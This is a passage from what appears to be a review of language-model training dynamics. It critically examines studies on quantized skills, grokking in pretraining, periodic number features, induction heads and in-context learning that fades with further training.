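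Michaud and colleagues also tested whether skills in text have the frequencies that the quantization model requires. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those with similar gradients, assuming that similar gradients indicate a shared mechanism. Many of the groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence. Given the loss exponent of 0.083, the group sizes should fall with rank as $k^{-1.083}$. The measured exponent was $-1.24$, which the researchers consider within the margin of error. However, when they applied the method to parity tasks with a known exponent of $-1.4$, it gave about $-1.1$. An error of 0.3 makes the agreement in text weak evidence.

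Michaud and colleagues had only one run per model size, so they couldn't rule out that some of the sharp drops in loss were accidental. Wang and colleagues compared three runs with different random seeds and found that the loss on the same token fell at similar times, so noise is unlikely to have produced the timing.

They also tested whether the learning times could help speed up training. From step 2,000, they gave a model more documents with many tokens whose learning times fell between steps 2,000 and 3,800. Its validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original data. In an artificial arithmetic task, they shifted 10 percentage points of the training data to examples that the model was about to learn, and it reached a target loss between 2.3 and 5.6 times sooner. The drops in loss on individual examples came earlier but were no steeper.

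A second experiment with the arithmetic task supports the argument from averaging more directly. When all difficulty levels were equally common, the model still learned easy problems before hard ones, but the total loss fell in a nearly straight line instead of following a power law. The distribution of learning times therefore affects the shape of the total loss curve. None of these experiments shows that the individual improvements are abrupt, because gradual improvements with clear midpoints would produce much the same results.

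The assumption that skills are independent is also doubtful. In their study of learning order across models, Liu and colleagues object that the quantization model usually treats skills as separate contributions and leaves out how one builds on another. They add that researchers have to search for the quanta after training, and that the quanta they find often don't match skills a person would recognise. Minniti and colleagues found that the dependence between skills can change with the data. They trained networks on simple parities and on tasks that combine each of these with another parity. When the two kinds of task were almost equally common, the networks learned the simple parities first. When the combined tasks were five times as common, the networks learned most of them first, apparently without building on the simple parities.

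Michaud and colleagues say discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption. They acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might explain gradual improvement more simply than many hidden steps. To compare these explanations, one could use POLCA to find groups of tokens in one training run, then measure the same groups along the matching directions in a second run with a different seed. If the steps are real, each group should change at about the same time in the second run, and over a much shorter period than the total loss does. If POLCA merely selected curves that happened to look sudden, the changes in the second run should be gradual.

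## Toy-model effects looked for in large mixed corpora

Methods such as POLCA search a language model's losses for sudden changes. Some researchers instead start with effects known from small networks and look for them in pretraining, including grokking, periodic number features, induction heads (which continue patterns from earlier in a text) and in-context learning that later fades. Of these, the abrupt appearance of induction heads carries over most clearly to pretraining.

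### Grokking

In the standard demonstration of grokking, a small network trains for many passes on part of a table of modular sums. It soon answers every training example correctly but fails on the rest of the table. Much later, its accuracy on the rest rises quickly to nearly 100%. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) calls the length of this delay the central open question. In the solvable model of *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026), the delay depends on the initial parameters, signal strength, regularization (penalties such as weight decay) and the number of examples per input dimension. Grokking can occur in this model even without weight decay.

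A language model sees most of its text only once, so its training loss already measures generalization. The model therefore can't fit the whole corpus first and generalize later, however many features the corpus contains. Researchers looking for grokking in pretraining have to define memorization differently.

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a training text as memorized once its loss was low and stayed within 0.05 of its final value. They matched groups of these texts with similar benchmark questions in mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry. Accuracy on each group of mathematics questions they plotted rose some time after the loss on the matching texts had levelled off. The delay was longer for texts that the model learned later, and there was no single jump across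 all the data.

This definition of memorization is loose. Li and colleagues chose the loss threshold for each subject so that 20–25% of the texts qualified. For chemistry they tried thresholds from 1.5 to 2.0, which correspond to typical token probabilities of 22% to 14%. A model that could recite a text would give its tokens probabilities close to 100%. A text may also count as memorized before the model has trained on it, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies might have called this generalization.

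The later rise may also be less sharp than it appears. The checkpoints are about 120,000 steps apart, nearly the length of Pythia's whole training, so a gradual improvement could look like a jump. Li and colleagues also grouped the questions by the checkpoint from which the model answered them reliably. Accuracy in each group has to rise around that checkpoint, so the grouping produces part of the jump.

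Their evidence from inside the model doesn't depend on this grouping of questions. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small networks and sends each token to only a few of them. After the loss on a group of texts had levelled off, the model kept changing how it processed them. Texts on the same subject continued to take more similar routes through these networks, while the routes of mathematics and code texts did not converge on each other. Route similarity also correlated with benchmark accuracy, at 0.93 to 0.98. But the published rank correlations have the values that four to six checkpoints would produce, and with so few points, almost any steadily changing quantity would correlate with accuracy.

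Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that Li and colleagues fine-tuned every checkpoint before testing it, so the delays may not come from pretraining alone. Muckatira's team instead tested models with 35 to 130 million parameters without fine-tuning them, every 100 steps for 2,000 steps of training on web text. They checked whether a model gave a grammatical sentence, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch", a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one, such as "Raymond is selling this sketches".

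For each pair of sentences, they searched the training text for the phrase that contains the difference, here "this sketch" or "this sketches". A pair counted as exposed if either phrase occurred. The table shows how much later accuracy reached 80% on the unexposed pairs than on the exposed ones, in three runs of the 60-million-parameter model:

| Grammatical pattern | Delay in steps |
|---|---|
| Determiner and noun, first set ("this sketch") | 500, 200, 100 |
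| Determiner and noun, second set | 0, 0, 0 |
| Subject and verb, first set ("Paula references") | 500, 300, 400 |
| Subject and verb, second set ("students perform") | 300, 900, threshold not reached |
| Irregular past forms ("the mushroom went") | 500, 600, 500 |
| Sentences with "there" ("there is soon to be") | 500, 400, 400 |

Of the 67 sets, only these six met the researchers' conditions. Their main analysis excludes the set without a delay, which leaves five patterns. Random divisions of the same sizes rarely produced delays this long.

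However, a random division doesn't control for word frequency. The words in phrases that occur in the training text are probably more common than the words in phrases that don't, and a model may learn the grammar of common words sooner without memorizing any phrase. A better comparison would match the exposed and unexposed pairs on the frequency of their individual words. A pair also counts as exposed even if its phrase first occurs at step 1,900, long after the model has reached 80%.

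The delays are also much milder than in the toy experiments. For irregular past forms, accuracy on unexposed pairs reached 80% after roughly twice as many steps as on exposed pairs. The difference in log-probability between the two sentences in each pair, a continuous measure, rose over the same period as accuracy, so the 80% threshold didn't create the improvement. For the first determiner set, this difference went from −1.87 at step 100 to 0.23 at step 500 and 3.12 at step 2,000.

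Grokking therefore does not occur across the whole corpus, and training for a single pass is enough to explain its absence. The delays in particular groups could be a changed form of grokking, or they could reflect differences in difficulty or frequency. Neither study shows that competition between features caused the delays, because neither changed the training mixture.

### Periodic number features

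When small networks grok modular addition, their accuracy on unseen sums jumps. According to earlier work that Li and colleagues review, the mechanism behind the jump grows gradually inside the network. It represents the numbers in circles. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, looked for the same kind of structure in transformers with 300 million parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens of web text. Each whole number from 0 to 999 was a single token with its own vector. They used a Fourier transform to measure how strongly the vectors repeat with period $T$. This is equivalent to grouping the numbers by their remainder after division by $T$ and measuring how far apart the groups' average vectors are:

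$$\Phi_T = \frac{N}{T}\sum_{r=0}^{T-1}\lVert \mu_r-\mu\rVert^2,$$

where $N = 1{,}000$, $\mu_r$ is the average vector of the numbers with remainder $r$, and $\mu$ is the average of all the vectors. For $T = 10$, a high $\Phi_T$ means that numbers with different last digits have different average vectors. The individual vectors may still overlap too much to tell the digits apart, so Fu and colleagues also trained a linear probe to read the last digit from each vector. They did the same for periods 2 and 5.

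Both measures increased smoothly during pretraining. Fu and colleagues contrast this with grokking, but the abrupt change in grokking is in task accuracy, so part of the contrast comes from the metric. The probe is the more informative measure because a model could develop a high $\Phi_T$ from the frequencies of numbers in the corpus alone. Those frequencies also have peaks at these periods, presumably because round numbers are common. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a higher $\Phi_{10}$ than the transformer, but the probe couldn't read the last digit from the LSTM's vectors.

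Fu and colleagues then changed the training text to find out where the information comes from. The table converts their chance-corrected scores to plain accuracy:

| Change to the training text | Last digit read correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| At most 8 numbers in each sequence | 79% |
| Sequences cut to 64 tokens | 75% |
| At most 1 number in each sequence | 51% |
| Sequences cut to 2 tokens | 47% |
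| Numbers swapped between texts | 36% |
| Every number replaced by a random one | Chance (10%) |

The growth may be smooth because several kinds of evidence contribute and each is useful without the others. In sparse parity, a partly right guess is no better than chance, but in text a single neighbouring token gives some information about a number. If so, the smoothness comes from the task itself rather than from competition with other features.

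The researchers also trained networks of the same size only on sums of up to three digits, with about 1,000 passes over 500,000 sums. With the AdamW optimizer, one run grokked and another never generalized. Model size therefore can't explain the lack of a jump on web text, but the two experiments also differ in task, number of passes and metric.

The data changes show which signals the features need, but Fu and colleagues compared the altered versions by final probe accuracy, not growth curves. A less varied corpus could still produce a sharper transition. The probe score is also an average over 1,000 numbers, so it could hide abrupt changes in individual vectors.

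### Induction heads

An induction head continues a sequence that has already occurred in the text. If "Zorvan Keld" appears early in a story and "Zorvan" appears again later, the head raises the probability of "Keld", even if the name never appeared in the training data. This usually requires two layers of attention. In the first layer, a previous-token head adds information about each token to the position after it, so the position of "Keld" also contains information about "Zorvan". In the second layer, the induction head attends to the position after an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token there.

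Induction heads form in toy tasks with only a few symbols, where the rules for which symbol follows which change with each sequence. According to *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025), networks trained on such a task first give every symbol equal probability, then predict from each symbol's frequency in the sequence, and finally form induction heads and predict from pairs of adjacent symbols. The heads also appear suddenly in language models early in pretraining, so averaging over a diverse corpus does not hide them.

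Aoyama and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 50 to 350 million parameters on up to 1 billion tokens of web text. To detect induction heads, they gave the models a random sequence twice and measured attention from each token in the second copy to the token that had followed it in the first. With $B$ sequences per batch and $C$ tokens per sequence, the number of training steps before the heads appeared was approximately

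$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}.$$

With sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 steps for a batch of 16 and 780 steps for a batch of 512. The larger batch takes fewer steps but about nine times as many tokens. Predicted and observed times had a correlation of 0.986, including for Pythia models with up to 7 billion parameters. Model size made no significant difference, so limited capacity probably doesn't determine when the heads appear.

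The researchers also varied the natural text by changing the share of training passages that contained a repeated word pair, while keeping the batch and sequence lengths fixed. When more passages contained a repeated pair, attention to the right token rose more steeply. When only 30% did, no induction heads formed. The share had no significant effect on when the heads appeared, but the researchers tested too few settings to rule out a moderate effect.

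Here the wait before the skill appears seems to depend mainly on how much text the model processes at each step, and the steepness of the rise on how much of that text copying helps predict. If repetition only strengthened the gradient signal, it should also affect the wait. In Nam and colleagues' formula for parity tasks, a rarer skill has both a longer wait and a slower rise.

Next, Aoyama and colleagues generated text from natural word-pair statistics and controlled two properties. Frequency is how often a token recurs after an earlier pair, as in "Zorvan Keld … Zorvan". Reliability is how often the same second token then follows. Across 60 models, the boundary for forming induction heads was approximately

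$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}.$$

For induction heads to form, reliability has to be about 37% at a frequency of 10% and about 89% at a frequency of 1%. The balance between frequency and reliability matters more than the total number of repeated pairs. Induction heads formed at 10% frequency and 90% reliability but not at 90% frequency and 10% reliability, although 9% of the tokens completed a repeated pair in both cases.

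In fully artificial text, the researchers also varied word frequencies and whether words belonged to categories whose members had similar neighbours. These properties made no difference well away from the boundary. Near it, at a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 30%, induction heads formed only in text with both word categories and Zipf-like frequencies, which are typical of a diverse corpus.

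The effect of sequence length does change in natural text. Aoyama and colleagues note that longer sequences delayed the transition in Zucchet and colleagues' recall task because the relevant item was harder to find. In web text, the heads appeared after fewer steps with longer sequences, which also contain more repeated pairs and give the model more tokens per step.

When the change appears to happen depends slightly on the metric. Accuracy rose later than attention because a prediction counts as correct only if the right token ranks first. If the right token rises from last place to second among 50,257 tokens, accuracy stays the same. Still, all four measures changed abruptly.

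### In-context learning that fades

In small transformers, in-context learning can emerge and then disappear with further training. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, used a task that a model could solve in two ways. Each sequence contained eight labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by an unlabelled one. Some of the eight showed the same character as the unlabelled image, so the model could copy their label. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorize the label instead.

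To test for copying, Singh and colleagues replaced the labels with 0s and 1s assigned at random in each sequence. Accuracy on this test rose above chance, then declined, even though training loss kept falling. An earlier experiment with the same settings showed no decline because it stopped after 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked. They describe the effect as the opposite of grokking, because the model moves from a more general solution to a less general one.

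Copying faded more slowly when there were more kinds of characters, so that each appeared less often. When character frequencies followed Zipf's law with an exponent of 1, copying appeared much later and faded slowly. With an exponent of 2, it never appeared. Model depth had no consistent effect, but regularization that penalized large parameters seemed to prevent the fading.

A second study, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), found that the strategy that replaces copying relies on both memory and context. The model uses memory to choose the label and ignores the image beside it, but the right label must still appear somewhere in the sequence. In the study's two-layer transformer, both strategies use almost the same second layer, while the first layer changes over time from attending to the previous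 token to attending to the current one.

The two strategies therefore help each other as well as compete. When the researchers trained a model on data that only copying could solve, it made little progress for a long time. When they gave it the second layer of a model that had finished training on the original task, it learned to copy quickly. They reproduced the rise and fall with a small mathematical model:

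$$L = \big(\lVert a^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \mu\big)\,\lVert d^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \alpha\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2.$$

The vector $a$ stands for the first layer's role in copying, and $d$ for its role in the memory-based strategy. Both strategies share $b$ and $c$. Stars mark the target values, and $\otimes$ combines vectors so that all of them must be right at once. The last term penalizes using $a$ and $d$ at the same time. The vector $d$ has eight times as many entries as $a$, so it takes longer to learn. When $\mu$ is positive, copying can never bring the loss to zero. Copying therefore develops first, and $a$ falls back to zero as $d$ catches up.

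If $\mu = 0$, copying works as well as memory in the long run and should persist. To test this, the researchers made the matching image identical to the final image instead of another drawing of the same character. Copying then lasted in the small transformer and showed no sign of decline in a 12-layer one. The fading in this task therefore comes from competition between strategies, and changing the data can stop it.

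Natural text provides a less direct test. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) examined checkpoints of MultiBERTs, language models trained on books and Wikipedia to fill in missing words. In sentences such as "The dog is happy", they replaced "dog" and "happy" with random vectors the models had never seen. Telling the noun from the adjective then required information from the rest of the sentence. The accuracy of a probe that attempted this using the models' internal activity peaked early in training and fell to chance by the end. They saw the same pattern in Pythia-1.4B.

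With ordinary words, the models also came to rely more on a word's identity and less on its position. In sentences such as "The happy is dog", the probe increasingly classified "happy" as an adjective, although it was in the noun's position. The benefit of context faded sooner for common words than for rare ones, presumably because the models had more chances to memorize common words.

This isn't conclusive evidence that the models lost the ability to use context. Anand and colleagues trained a new probe for every checkpoint on ordinary sentences, in which the word itself usually indicates its part of speech. Late in training, the probe could rely on the word even if positional information was still present. Random vectors may also become less like real word vectors during training. Training the probe on sentences with random vectors, and testing it on new ones, would show whether the positional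 information is still there.

Experiments on artificial sentences provide stronger evidence of competition. The model's ability to handle random words faded whether word frequencies were equal or very unequal, and weight decay didn't preserve it. The ability persisted when the researchers reset all the word vectors every 1,000 steps, which kept the model from relying on memorized words.

Large language models can still learn from examples in the prompt at the end of pretraining, so in-context learning as a whole doesn't disappear. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) describes a possible explanation for both results. Copying is at first more accurate for rare classes, but memory overtakes it once the model has seen a class often enough. In a corpus with very unequal frequencies, the model would switch to memory for common items while continuing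 to use context for rare ones. An average over all items could hide these switches.

A model also cannot memorize everything that appears in prompts. One experiment in *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) trained a small transformer on about 400 million different sets of labels, far too many for it to store. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* that predicting text from many different sources requires a model to adapt to its context. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* that fine-tuning a pretrained large language model on different collections of prompts can still lead it to rely on either context or memory.

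### Which experiments varied the data

To show that competition between features changes an effect, an experiment has to vary the data and follow the effect during training. The studies differ in how far they do this:

| Study | Changes to the data | Followed the effect over training in each version? |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, grokking | None | No |
| Muckatira and colleagues, grokking | None | No |
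| Fu and colleagues, number features | Removed links between numbers and their context in web text | No, compared final probe accuracy |
| Aoyama and colleagues, induction heads | Share of web passages with repeated pairs; frequency and reliability in generated text | Yes for web text |
| Singh and colleagues, fading (both studies) | Number, frequency and variety of characters; whether matching images are identical | Yes, in artificial tasks |
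| Anand and colleagues, fading | Word frequencies | Yes for artificial sentences; no changes to natural text |

Only Aoyama and colleagues changed natural text and measured both when an effect appeared and how sharp it was. But they varied how much copying helps predict the text, not how many other features the model had to learn alongside copying. A test of competition would keep the repeated pairs fixed and vary the rest of the text, for example by drawing it from one subject or from a hundred. Gu and colleagues' biography experiments come closer to this design because they kept the facts the same and changed how much web text surrounded them. However, they studied stored facts rather than any of these four effects.
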